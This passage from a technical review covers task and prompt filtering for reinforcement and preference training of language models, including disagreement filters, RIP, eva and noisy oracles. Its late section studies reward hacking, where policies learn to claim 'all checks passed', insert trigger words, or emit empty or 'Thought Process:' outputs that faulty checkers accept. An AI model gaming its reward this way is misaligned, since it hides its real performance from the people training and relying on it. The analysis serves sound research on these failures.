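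The saving applies only to questions the model keeps. A question whose answers all agree still uses all W answers, and most questions were of this kind. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 69.3% of its own questions correctly every time and 13.0% incorrectly every time, which left 17.7%. The larger but older Qwen3-8B kept only 13.1%. Each model generated just under four answers per question, so W was probably about four. With so few answers, the filter discards many questions that would have been useful. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 has only a 34% chance of producing a disagreement in four attempts, compared with 57% in eight.

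Early stopping also gives a poor estimate of the pass rate, because one right and one wrong answer could come from a question that the model solves 10% or 90% of the time. Early stopping therefore suits a filter that runs before training, as in LongZero. A loop like DAPO needs the whole group of rollouts, because it trains on the same rollouts that it checks for disagreement.

### Stricter limits on difficulty

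A loop can use a band filter, which keeps only tasks with an estimated pass rate between two thresholds, rather than every task on which rollouts disagree. *Vela*, by the AllSpark Team (2026), applies this kind of filter to mean scores instead of pass rates. Its tasks ask a model to study a person's activity on a social media platform and predict or explain what the person did next. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered each of 100,000 tasks four times, with each answer scored between 0 and 1, and the filter kept tasks with a mean score from 0.2 to 0.8. About 75,000 tasks remained after this filter and a later check on the responses chosen for training. The team does not say how many each step removed.

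With pass-or-fail verdicts and four attempts, this band would accept one, two or three passes, which is the same as requiring a mixed group. With continuous scores, the two rules can give different results. Four answers that all score 0.5 fall in the band despite their identical scores, while scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.7 average 0.175 and fall outside it. This does no harm in *Vela*, which uses the filter to select tasks for supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate a single good response to each task and needs no contrast between responses. A preference loop that used the band would also need to check for differences within the group.

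XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026), in *Turing LLM Post-Training*, requires more evidence of disagreement. Its filter samples at least four responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if at least two pass and at least two fail. A single lucky guess or mistaken oracle verdict therefore cannot make an otherwise uniform group count as mixed. With the minimum of four responses, though, the rule accepts only an even split, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 produces one just 37.5% of the time. With eight responses, the same prompt meets the rule 93% of the time. The team does not report how its model would have performed without the filter.

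ReNCE, a method by Zhang and Stratos, filters out easy tasks more strictly than hard ones. It compares each correct rollout in a group with all the incorrect ones and raises its probability relative to theirs. A task enters the batch only if at least one of its eight rollouts is correct and no more than half are. If more than 80% are correct, which means seven or eight, ReNCE removes the task permanently. Tasks with zero, five or six correct rollouts miss the current batch but can return later.

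The table shows how often each rule would keep a task after eight pass-or-fail rollouts.

| Rule | Correct rollouts required | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement (*DAPO*, Kakkar and colleagues) | 1 to 7 | 7.7% | 99.2% | 57.0% |
| Two of each (*Turing LLM Post-Training*) or a band of 0.2 to 0.8 (*Vela*) | 2 to 6 | 0.3% | 93.0% | 18.7% |
| No more than half correct (Zhang and Stratos) | 1 to 4 | 7.7% | 63.3% | 0.5% |

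The stricter limit seemed to help ReNCE a good deal. The model averaged 63.0% on the six benchmarks with it and 58.9% with the ordinary rule, which accepts any mixed group. It made almost no difference to DAPO, which scored 61.5% with the stricter limit and 61.8% without it. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with many correct answers and few wrong ones offer little contrast and may add noise, and that GRPO is less sensitive to them because of how it normalises advantages.

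Across four repeated evaluations, the benchmark scores had standard deviations of 6.6 to 9.6 points (averaged over the six benchmarks), so a four-point gap from one training run is only suggestive. The course of training is better evidence. With the ordinary rule, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable, and Zhang and Stratos saw a similar pattern when they trained with a DPO loss on pairs from mixed groups. A rule that works well for GRPO may therefore be too permissive for training on explicit pairs.

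Removing tasks permanently carries a risk that the benchmark scores don't measure. A task with a pass rate of 0.7 has about a one-in-four chance of seven or eight correct rollouts each time the loop draws it. Over several draws, the loop will probably discard the task as mastered even though the policy still fails it 30% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that easy tasks are worth keeping, at least for GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted training problems by how a model performed in eight attempts and trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the different groups. Problems with mixed results gave the largest gains, but problems the model had solved all eight times also gave small, steady gains. Combining these two groups worked better than training on the full collection, which also included problems the model had failed every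 time. This fits the calculation above. A task with a pass rate of 0.95 produces eight passes two-thirds of the time and a useful disagreement the rest of the time, so one uniform group is weak evidence that the task is no longer useful for training.

A filter that runs before training can also keep a task whose rollouts all agree during training. A task with a pass rate of 0.9 may produce a mixed group during filtering, but there is then a 43% chance that its next eight rollouts will all be correct. DAPO avoids this problem by testing and training on the same rollouts.

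### Tasks that the policy always fails

Wan and Chen inspected the questions that their models always failed and found that many were defective, for instance because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. Discarding every question that the models always fail improves the task set by removing these defective ones, but it also removes valid questions that the policy cannot yet answer, and the policy may learn the most from those.

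The SQL experiments show how this limits training. Kakkar and colleagues measured the share of test questions for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Reinforcement learning alone raised this share only from 76.9% to 77.2%, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.7%. The policy became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer. With only a pass-or-fail reward, groups with no correct rollout would have added nothing to training even without a filter. But in this system the smaller rewards might have given some of those groups useful advantages, so dynamic sampling may have contributed to the limit by removing them.

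To help the model solve harder questions, the researchers showed it the correct query for each training question on which all 16 attempts had failed. The model wrote out reasoning that led to the query, and they kept this reasoning only if the resulting query ran correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and on its own correct solutions to easier questions. The share of test questions with at least one correct attempt rose to 81.3%. When reinforcement learning started from this model, accuracy on a single attempt reached 74.3%, which was 0.7 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. This modest gain came from helping the model solve tasks that a filter would otherwise have kept discarding.

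### The pull towards the reference model

A uniform group is not always entirely useless, because the original GRPO's penalty for departing from the reference model, known as the KL penalty, still applies to it. Leaving out the clipping rule, each token contributes

$$\rho\,\hat{A} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

to the quantity that training increases. Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated the rollout, and Â is the rollout's advantage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a uniform group Â is zero, so the first term disappears. The second term remains and pulls the policy back towards the reference model on that task.

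*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this effect by training only on problems with uniform verdicts. The researchers picked these from MATH, a collection of competition problems, using 512 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The problems gave no advantages to learn from, so the KL penalty dominated the updates, and for this reason the researchers left such problems out of their other experiments. The result also means that removing uniform groups not only saves time but also changes the training objective whenever β is above zero.

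The filter need not weaken the KL penalty overall, because the groups that replace the uniform ones carry their own KL term, but it does change which tasks the penalty covers. If the policy solves a task every time, the loop stops holding it near the reference model on that task, and its behaviour there can drift as it learns from other tasks. This could let old skills deteriorate, but the MATH experiment did not test for that. Any such drift would eventually produce wrong answers. The group would then be mixed again, and the task would return to training unless the loop had removed it permanently.

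DAPO drops the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Without the penalty, a uniform group contributes nothing. Kakkar and colleagues combined dynamic sampling with a penalty that they reduced in stages, setting β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. On a smaller Gemma 4 model, this schedule gave 2.1 points more accuracy than training with no penalty.

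The penalty also slowed the fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and from 0.40 to 0.10 without it. As entropy falls, the rollouts in a group become more alike and are more likely to receive the same verdict, so a mild KL penalty may help preserve the disagreements the filter selects for. But both runs used dynamic sampling, so the comparison measures the penalty's effect on mixed groups and does not show how much the discarded groups would have added.

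## Choosing prompts when the oracle gives scores

A reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. Eight packing lists for a weekend in Oslo might score 0.141, 0.143, 0.146 and so on, so a filter that drops only prompts whose rollouts all score the same would drop almost none. Counting scores above a cut-off as passes would treat good and excellent answers alike, and packing lists have no natural pass mark. A judge that scores in whole points does produce ties, but a one-point difference may still be noise.

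The loop therefore needs a rule for which score differences matter. The usual measure is the reward gap, the difference between the oracle's scores for the chosen and the rejected response. If the loop pairs the best response with the worst, the gap is the range of scores in the group. Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) discards prompts with large gaps, while eva favours them.

### Discarding prompts with large gaps

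Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, introduced RIP to filter prompts by the responses they produce. They assume that an unclear or contradictory prompt leads to poor responses, and also to highly variable ones, because the model has to guess what the prompt leaves out and guesses differently each time. RIP therefore keeps a prompt only if it passes limits on three measures:

- **Score of the rejected response:** it must be high enough.
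- **Length of the rejected response:** it must be long enough.
- **Reward gap:** it must be small enough.

The length limit is the oddest of these. Yu and colleagues justify it with studies that link the length of responses, including rejected ones, to the quality of the trained model. The limit also removes clear questions that have short answers, such as "What is the capital of Peru?"

The main RIP experiment used 20,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each message, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The best and worst responses to each message formed a pair for training the same Llama model with DPO. The best filter set each limit at the median: a length of at least 1,878 (presumably characters), a rejected score of at least 0.126 and a score gap of at most 0.042. One of the paper's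 tables reverses the last inequality sign, but the text is clear that RIP keeps small gaps.

| Prompts used for training | Number | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Limits on rejected score and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| All three limits | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

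WildBench is another benchmark of difficult user requests. Training on less than a quarter of the prompts produced a better model on all three benchmarks. Nearly all of the improvement came from the limits on the rejected response. Adding the gap limit raised the Arena-Hard score by 0.8 points, well within the reported margin of error of about two points. In two further experiments, on prompts the model wrote and on a dataset with human ratings, the best filters had no gap limit.

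The gap is somewhat informative by itself. Training on the half of the prompts with the smallest gaps gave an average validation score of 0.1854, compared with 0.1799 for the half with the largest gaps and 0.1831 for all prompts. ArmoRM also produced these scores, so they partly measure how well the model learned ArmoRM's preferences. The gap also overlaps with the rejected score, since a very bad worst response lowers the rejected score and widens the gap. This probably explains why the gap limit added so little once the other two were in place.

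Yu and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo rate the prompts without seeing any responses. It rated 31.6% of the unfiltered prompts as poor, and none of those that passed RIP. When only the limit on the rejected score was applied, 7.9% of the remaining prompts were poor, compared with 26.5% when only the gap limit was applied. RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had refused to answer on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts, because refusals tend to be short and score badly. These prompts made up 12.3% of the original set. A model that needs to learn when and how to refuse would lose these examples.

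The method also worked with a larger model, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct. Filtering with the same limits kept 17,725 of 40,000 prompts, and training on those gave an Arena-Hard score of 82.9, compared with 70.5 for training on all of them. The choice of oracle made more difference. When a 405-billion-parameter Llama model replaced ArmoRM in scoring the responses, filtering raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate by 4.2 points rather than 9.4. Asking the 405B model to rate the prompts instead of the responses did not help on AlpacaEval, though it raised the Arena-Hard score to as much as 42.0.

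### RIP on real user conversations

In Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, the training pairs come from users' follow-up messages. If a user replies to an answer with "Could you provide more details?", the model rewrites the answer. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Two filters then apply. The first discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original. The second is RIP, which requires:

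- a rejected response with a length of at least 1,878;
- a rejected reward of at least −1;
- a reward gap of at most 1.

The scores come from a different reward model, Athene-RM-8B, so these limits are not comparable with 0.126 and 0.042. The length limit is still 1,878, which in the WildChat experiment was the median length of the worst of 64 responses. Here the rejected response is a single ordinary answer, so the number no longer has that meaning.

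The gap now also measures how much the user's feedback improved the answer. Jin and colleagues still discard pairs with large gaps because they think such gaps suggest that the prompt has several interpretations, but this also discards the rewrites that helped most. If Athene's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people would prefer the rewrite at the limit, a gap of 1, so at least 27% would prefer the original in every pair that is kept.

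Filtering as a whole clearly helped. When a model judged responses from the user's point of view, training raised the win rate by only 2.5 points without filters and by about 23 points with them. But the unfiltered run left out both RIP and the check that the rewrite is better, so the comparison does not show how much RIP contributed. Much of the gain may come from the check, because without it some pairs train the model on the wrong preference.

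### Favouring prompts with large gaps

The system eva, from Ye and colleagues, treats a large gap as a sign that a prompt is informative. The version for DPO works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and record the best score minus the worst.
2. Draw a subset of prompts, each with probability proportional to this difference.
3. Have a language model rewrite the drawn prompts to make them more complex or more varied.
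4. Sample responses to the new prompts, pair the best with the worst, and train the policy.
5. Repeat with the new prompts.

The justification is based on regret, which is how far the current policy's reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so eva uses the best response in the group as a stand-in. On this view, a large gap means that the policy can already answer the prompt well but often fails to.

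This is the same idea as keeping mixed groups. With verdicts of 1 and 0, the best score minus the worst is 1 for a mixed group and 0 for a uniform one, so eva would draw only mixed groups. A gap limit below 1, as in RIP, would keep only uniform groups. The disagreement between the two methods therefore applies only to scores, where a large gap might come from a faulty prompt or an erratic response rather than something the policy can learn.

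Ye and colleagues compared several ways of drawing prompts on Gemma-2-9B. Each row below shows the result of a further round with rewritten prompts, starting from the DPO-trained model that scored 51.6% on Arena-Hard and 55.0% on AlpacaEval:

| Prompts drawn in proportion to | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst (eva's default) | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Best score minus mean | 60.0 | 56.0 |
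| Best score minus second best | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Mean score | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Nothing (uniform sampling) | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Inverse of the mean score | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Variance of the scores | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Inverse of best minus worst | 52.3 | 53.8 |

On Arena-Hard, eva scores 2.6 points higher when it mostly rewrites prompts with large gaps than when it samples prompts uniformly. When the measure is inverted, so that eva mostly rewrites prompts with small gaps, it scores 5.2 points lower than with uniform sampling. Rewriting prompts seems to matter more than choosing which ones to rewrite, because uniform sampling already achieves 5.9 points of eva's 8.5-point improvement. On AlpacaEval, the differences are small, and the inverted measure does slightly better than uniform sampling.

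The low figure for variance is hard to explain. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst scores is close to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so the gap and the variance should rank prompts in almost the same order. Concentration on the top of the ranking doesn't seem to explain the figure. Sampling by variance is more concentrated than sampling by gap, since a prompt with twice the gap gets four times the weight, but taking only the prompts with the largest gaps is also highly concentrated, and it reached 59.5. Each figure is a single result, and an unexplained five-point difference between such similar measures is a reason to be cautious about smaller differences.

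The researchers also trained on selected prompts without rewriting them. Arena-Hard rose to 55.3 when they sampled prompts in proportion to the gap and to 56.1 when they took the prompts with the largest gaps, but AlpacaEval fell by nearly a point. The comparison has no run on unrewritten prompts that had small gaps or were chosen at random, so the improvement might come from another round of training rather than from the selection.

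### Three prompts under both rules

Suppose an oracle scores four responses to each of three prompts from 1 to 10. In this example, RIP keeps a prompt only if its worst response scores at least 4, is at most 3 points below the best, and is at least 1,878 characters long.

| Prompt | Scores | Length of worst response | Gap | Chance per draw in eva | RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix it", with nothing attached | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 200 | 6 | 50% | Discards (fails all three limits) |
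| Plan a week of gluten-free dinners for four on £60 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 2,400 | 5 | 42% | Discards (fails the gap limit) |
| Explain bicycle gears to a ten-year-old | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 2,000 | 1 | 8% | Keeps |

A rule that only requires disagreement keeps all three prompts. Eva ranks them by gap in the order "Fix it", the dinners, the gears, and RIP ranks them in the reverse order. Sampling by variance keeps eva's order but makes the chances of selection more extreme, at 60%, 37% and 3%.

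Neither ranking is obviously right. "Fix it" looks like a waste of training, unless the response that scored 8 asked what needed fixing, which is a useful habit to learn. The dinner request is clear and demanding. The policy can write a good plan but sometimes goes over budget or includes ordinary pasta, so this prompt is the one most worth keeping, and RIP discards it. Training on the gears prompt will probably change little because the policy already explains gears well. Unlike the gap, the worst score and the length can separate the faulty prompt from the demanding one.

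### Possible explanations for the conflict

Large gaps may come mostly from ambiguous prompts, as RIP assumes. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tested part of this assumption. They sorted 1,500 prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset that eva starts from, by how well each met a list of quality criteria. Llama 3 8B then wrote several responses to each. The best and worst responses to low-rated prompts both scored lower than those to high-rated prompts. This supports the claim that poor prompts produce poor responses, but not that they produce more variable ones, because the gap can widen, narrow or stay the same when both scores fall.

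The WildChat results are also evidence against ambiguity as the main cause, because the gap limit alone removed so few poor prompts. Yu and colleagues found that prompts with large gaps included groups of questions about code, software and other technical subjects, which were not necessarily low-quality. They suggest these questions lacked detail, but a clear technical question can also produce a large gap, since one mistake can ruin an answer. The prompts in eva shift towards mathematics and code over successive rounds, so RIP may be discarding some of the kinds of prompt that eva multiplies.

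The starting data might matter too. WildChat contains fragments of stories, pasted code and messages with no question, while UltraFeedback was assembled more carefully. A large gap is more likely to indicate a faulty prompt in WildChat and a useful challenge in UltraFeedback. This explanation fits a result from Lee and colleagues, who applied RIP to UltraFeedback and got an AlpacaEval win rate of 8.6%, compared with 11.9% without filtering.

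That result is weak evidence about the data, however, because the policy was also much weaker than the one in the WildChat experiment. Its win rate was only about 7% before preference training, compared with 20.9% for the WildChat policy. RIP also raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% when applied to HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with human-rated responses. The best filter for HelpSteer2 used only the length limit, though small gaps again did better than large ones on the validation set.

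Another possible explanation is that eva rewrites its prompts. RIP measures the gap on the pair it trains on, whereas eva measures it on an old prompt and then trains on a new one. The rewrite might turn "Fix it" into a request to correct a particular paragraph, in which case the faults of the old prompt no longer matter. Lee and colleagues found that repairing prompts can work much better than discarding them. They selected prompts for which the worse of two responses scored below 0.13 on ArmoRM, close to RIP's limit of 0.126, and had GPT-4o rewrite them using feedback on what was wrong. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 11.9% to 18.8%, whereas filtering by reward lowered it to 9.0%.

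A prompt that is bad for training may therefore be a good starting point for a new one. But Lee and colleagues chose prompts by their low scores rather than their large gaps. Selection also still matters when prompts are rewritten, since eva rewrote the prompts in the inverted run too, and that run did worst.

### Prompt choice and pair choice

Studies of how to build preference pairs might seem to settle whether large gaps are good, but they vary something else. The gap in a pair can be written as

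$$\text{reward gap} = k\,s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt and k is how many standard deviations separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The value of s depends on the prompt, the policy and the oracle. The loop controls k through its choice of responses. With scores on a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 responses are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 200 about 5.5. RIP and eva mainly select prompts by s.

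In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts fixed and varied k. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, scored them with ArmoRM, and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, producing 84 models.

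Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one two below it usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. The win rate was 34.6% when both responses came from the upper part of the range and were only one standard deviation apart. A wide gap therefore helps for a given prompt, but the very worst response is a poor choice for the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that pairing the best with the worst causes overfitting, because it gave the lowest training loss but not the best model.

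These results are compatible with RIP, because a loop can prefer prompts with a small s and still choose well-separated responses for each prompt. They also raise the possibility that RIP is partly correcting for bad pairs. The worst of 64 responses may be an accident, such as one that stops halfway, and RIP then discards the whole prompt because of it.

Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 20,000 WildChat prompts and replacing the worst response with one at the 25th percentile. AlpacaEval did not improve, but Arena-Hard rose from 37.9 to 40.7 and WildBench from 41.5 to 44.5. Better pairing recovered about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three-quarters on WildBench. They conclude that the prompts are the real problem. The AlpacaEval result supports that, but the choice of pair seems to explain a good part of the effect on the other two benchmarks.

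### The policy's own gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also select the pairs with the smallest gaps, but their gap comes from the policy rather than the oracle. In the notation of the DPO loss, this implicit reward gap is β[h(y_w) − h(y_l)], which measures how much more strongly the policy prefers the chosen response than the reference model does. They argue that the policy learns the most from these pairs, because DPO's training signal weakens as the implicit gap grows.

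The argument does not apply directly to the model in training, because all its implicit gaps are zero at the start. Qi and colleagues instead measure the gap with another model that has already had preference training, which amounts to predicting which pairs will remain difficult. They also rank negative gaps first. A negative gap means this other model prefers the rejected response, so the selection may include mislabeled pairs.

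The method nevertheless worked well with 10% of the data. On Skywork, a set of 77,000 pairs, the selected tenth gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 20.6%, compared with 19.6% for a random tenth and 18.1% for the full set. On UltraFeedback, the selected tenth and the full set both gave 18.4%, compared with 17.5% for a random tenth.

This does not support RIP's gap limit, because a pair can have a small implicit gap and a large reward gap. Suppose the oracle scores one dinner plan 9 and another 4, but the policy has not learned to favour the better plan. The policy can still learn from that pair, so it would suit both eva and Qi and colleagues' method. Their main experiments did not compare small implicit gaps with large ones, or measure how the implicit gap relates to the oracle's scores.

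None of these studies compares RIP's and eva's rules on the same prompts with the same policy, oracle and number of responses. They therefore don't test whether large gaps are harmful among clear prompts, whether the better rule changes between WildChat and UltraFeedback, or whether large-gap prompts are useful only after rewriting. A direct test would first apply RIP's limits on the score and length of the rejected response, which would remove prompts like "Fix it". It would then train separately on the remaining large-gap and small-gap prompts, with and without rewriting, on both datasets. If the large-gap prompts gave better results, the dinner request would be worth keeping and RIP's third limit would be a mistake.

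## When the oracle's mistakes pass the filter

A disagreement filter keeps any task whose rollouts receive mixed verdicts, even if the verdicts are mixed only because the oracle made a mistake. Suppose a task is impossible and the oracle wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts. If its errors are independent, it rejects all eight rollouts in a group with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. In the other 34% of cases, it accepts at least one failure, so the filter keeps the task. The same happens to a task that the policy always solves if the oracle wrongly rejects 5% of correct attempts.

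### How false disagreement adds up

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. A pool of 1,000 tasks contains 400 that are impossible, 400 that the policy has mastered, and 200 that it solves half the time. The oracle wrongly accepts 5% of failed rollouts and wrongly rejects 5% of successful ones, with each error independent of the others. On the last 200 tasks these errors cancel out, so the oracle still accepts half the rollouts.

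| Type of task | Tasks | Chance of any disagreement | Groups kept | Chance of at least two passes and two failures | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 400 | 33.7% | 135 | 5.7% | 23 |
| Mastered | 400 | 33.7% | 135 | 5.7% | 23 |
| Solved half the time | 200 | 99.2% | 198 | 93.0% | 186 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 468 | | 232 |

Of the 468 groups that show any disagreement, 270 (58%) contain no real contrast between right and wrong answers. Requiring at least two passes and two failures cuts this to 46 of 232 (20%), because a group without a real contrast then gets through only if the oracle makes at least two mistakes in it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or 5.7%.

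The false share would be 58% without a filter too, since uniform groups contribute nothing to the update. But with the filter, the policy learns from more real contrasts and more false ones in each update. An unfiltered batch of 1,000 groups would contain 198 real contrasts and 270 false ones, while a filtered batch of the same size would contain about 424 real and 576 false. The false share also grows as training succeeds, reaching 75% once the policy has mastered half of the 200 useful tasks.

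The stricter rule also discards valid tasks that the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a valid task 5% of the time and the oracle is perfect, the task produces the same pattern of verdicts as the impossible one, so the rule discards both 94% of the time. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help a filter that accepts any disagreement, because the oracle has more chances to make a mistake. With 16 rollouts, the impossible task gets mixed verdicts 56% of the time. More rollouts help a band filter, because the estimated pass rate settles near 5%, well below a lower limit of, say, 20%.

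### Errors that rollouts share

The calculation assumes random errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors on an impossible task reward different wrong answers at different times, so their effects tend to cancel out. They still waste computation and make updates noisier, especially in GRPO, which gives a rare success a large weight.

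Errors can also be correlated within a group of rollouts, because a wrong stored answer or a checker that can't parse fractions can affect many of them at once. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts, although differences in task difficulty may explain part of it.

Correlation makes false disagreement less common but harder to filter out. An error that affects every rollout turns eight failures into eight passes, so the group stays uniform. The beta-binomial distribution models partly shared errors by letting the error rate vary from task to task. With an average error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.53, an impossible task looks mixed only 11% of the time, compared with 34% for independent errors. But it passes the two-and-two rule 6.6% of the time, slightly more often than with independent errors, because correlated mistakes tend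 to cluster.

### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

Suppose the oracle is a judge that accepts any response that claims "all checks passed", and three of eight rollouts on an impossible task make this claim. The judge accepts those three and rejects the other five, the same split as in the train question. The estimated pass rate is 0.375, so the task looks ideal for training because it passes the disagreement filter, the two-and-two rule and a filter that keeps pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8.

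A task whose oracle wrongly accepts a certain claim also behaves like a learnable task during training. Until a rollout makes the claim, every response fails and the filter drops the task as too hard. Once some rollouts make it, the accepted responses share a feature that the rejected ones lack, so the policy can learn to produce it. The pass rate then rises towards 1, as it would if the policy were learning to solve the task, and the loop eventually drops the task as mastered. The filter therefore keeps the task during exactly the period when the policy can learn the exploit.

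Impossible tasks reinforce this exploit most strongly, because the claim raises the chance of acceptance from 0 to 1. On a task that the policy solves half the time, the claim raises the chance only from 0.5 to 1, and on a mastered task it makes no difference. Loose tests in coding tasks create the same opportunity when some rollouts find the gap and others don't.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that planted such faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. Accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct checker, but at 0.6% with one that accepted any response containing the word "python". With a checker that accepted any response opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger word earned and how often the policy produced it at the start,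 so a low initial error rate offers little protection.

Unplanned faults can have the same effect. In one study in the survey, a judge was susceptible to phrases that sound like the start of a reasoned answer, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to output nothing.

### How stable difficulty labels are

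Even a perfect oracle would leave some tasks in the wrong category, because a few rollouts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how rough this estimate is. They re-examined a claim by Chen and colleagues that some hard problems are "unlearnable", meaning that the policy occasionally solves them but hardly improves with training.

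The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems from MATH, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and discarding groups whose rollouts all received the same reward. Average reward on the supposedly unlearnable problems still rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 on the learnable ones. The model did learn some problems more slowly, but which problems were in the slow set depended heavily on how the researchers chose it.

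A problem counted as hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1, and 292 problems met this threshold when the model attempted each one 128 times. Chen and colleagues' rule also excludes problems that never earned a reward during training. Excluding problems that went unrewarded in at least one of five training runs removed 218 and left 74 "unlearnable" problems, but the model solved 116 of the removed problems at least once in the 128 attempts. Excluding only those that went unrewarded in all five runs left 228.

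To isolate the effect of sampling, Chakma and colleagues labelled the problems twice with the same saved model, using 32 new rollouts each time. They measured agreement as the number of problems labelled hard both times divided by the number labelled hard at least once. Agreement was 0.80 for the same model and 0.75 for models from different training runs. Sampling alone produced about four-fifths as much disagreement as there was between runs.

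They then predicted the agreement for any number of rollouts, N. If q_N(p) is the probability that a problem with pass rate p is labelled hard, and F is the distribution of pass rates in the task set, the predicted agreement is

$$J_N = \frac{\int q_N(p)^2\,dF(p)}{\int \left[2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2\right]dF(p)}$$

The numerator is the expected share of problems labelled hard both times, and the denominator is the share labelled hard at least once.

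| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data. The researchers recorded their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring them. In both cases, the measured agreement was about 0.03 higher than predicted, but within the predicted range.

The figure for eight rollouts applies directly to one side of a disagreement filter. One pass in eight is already 12.5%, so "hard" means all eight rollouts failed. If two rounds each label 100 problems as hard, an agreement of 0.63 means about 77 problems are in both sets.

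Agreement also depends on how a loop combines its rollouts. Using 128 rollouts for a single estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring every block to label the problem hard gave 0.79. These numbers would differ for another model or task set because they depend on how many problems lie near the threshold.

Chen and colleagues had explained the slow learning by showing that hard problems push the model's parameters in less similar directions than easy ones do. Part of this difference arose because the hard problems had fewer correct rollouts to average, a median of 8 compared with 65. Using equal numbers of correct rollouts reduced the ratio between the two groups from 2.3 to 1.5, but this was possible only for the hard problems with the most correct rollouts.

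Training can still work when some labels are unstable. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of selecting hard problems for removal, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. They trained five models with each method, plus controls with the same number of problems removed at random. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size, so it doesn't show that the choice of method is harmless. The answer checker stayed the same throughout, so the results measure the effect of sampling, which more rollouts would reduce, and not the effect of oracle errors.

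### Training with a noisy oracle

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the outcome of training depends on one number,

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

This J is unrelated to the agreement J_N above. It is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In the paper's mathematical model, the policy improves whenever J is positive, except on tasks it always or never solves, where its success rate doesn't change. Random errors only slow the improvement. The oracle in the invented pool is good by this measure, with J = 0.9, and its false contrasts waste effort without pushing the policy in a consistent direction.

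One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and randomly flipped the verdicts on individual rollouts. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
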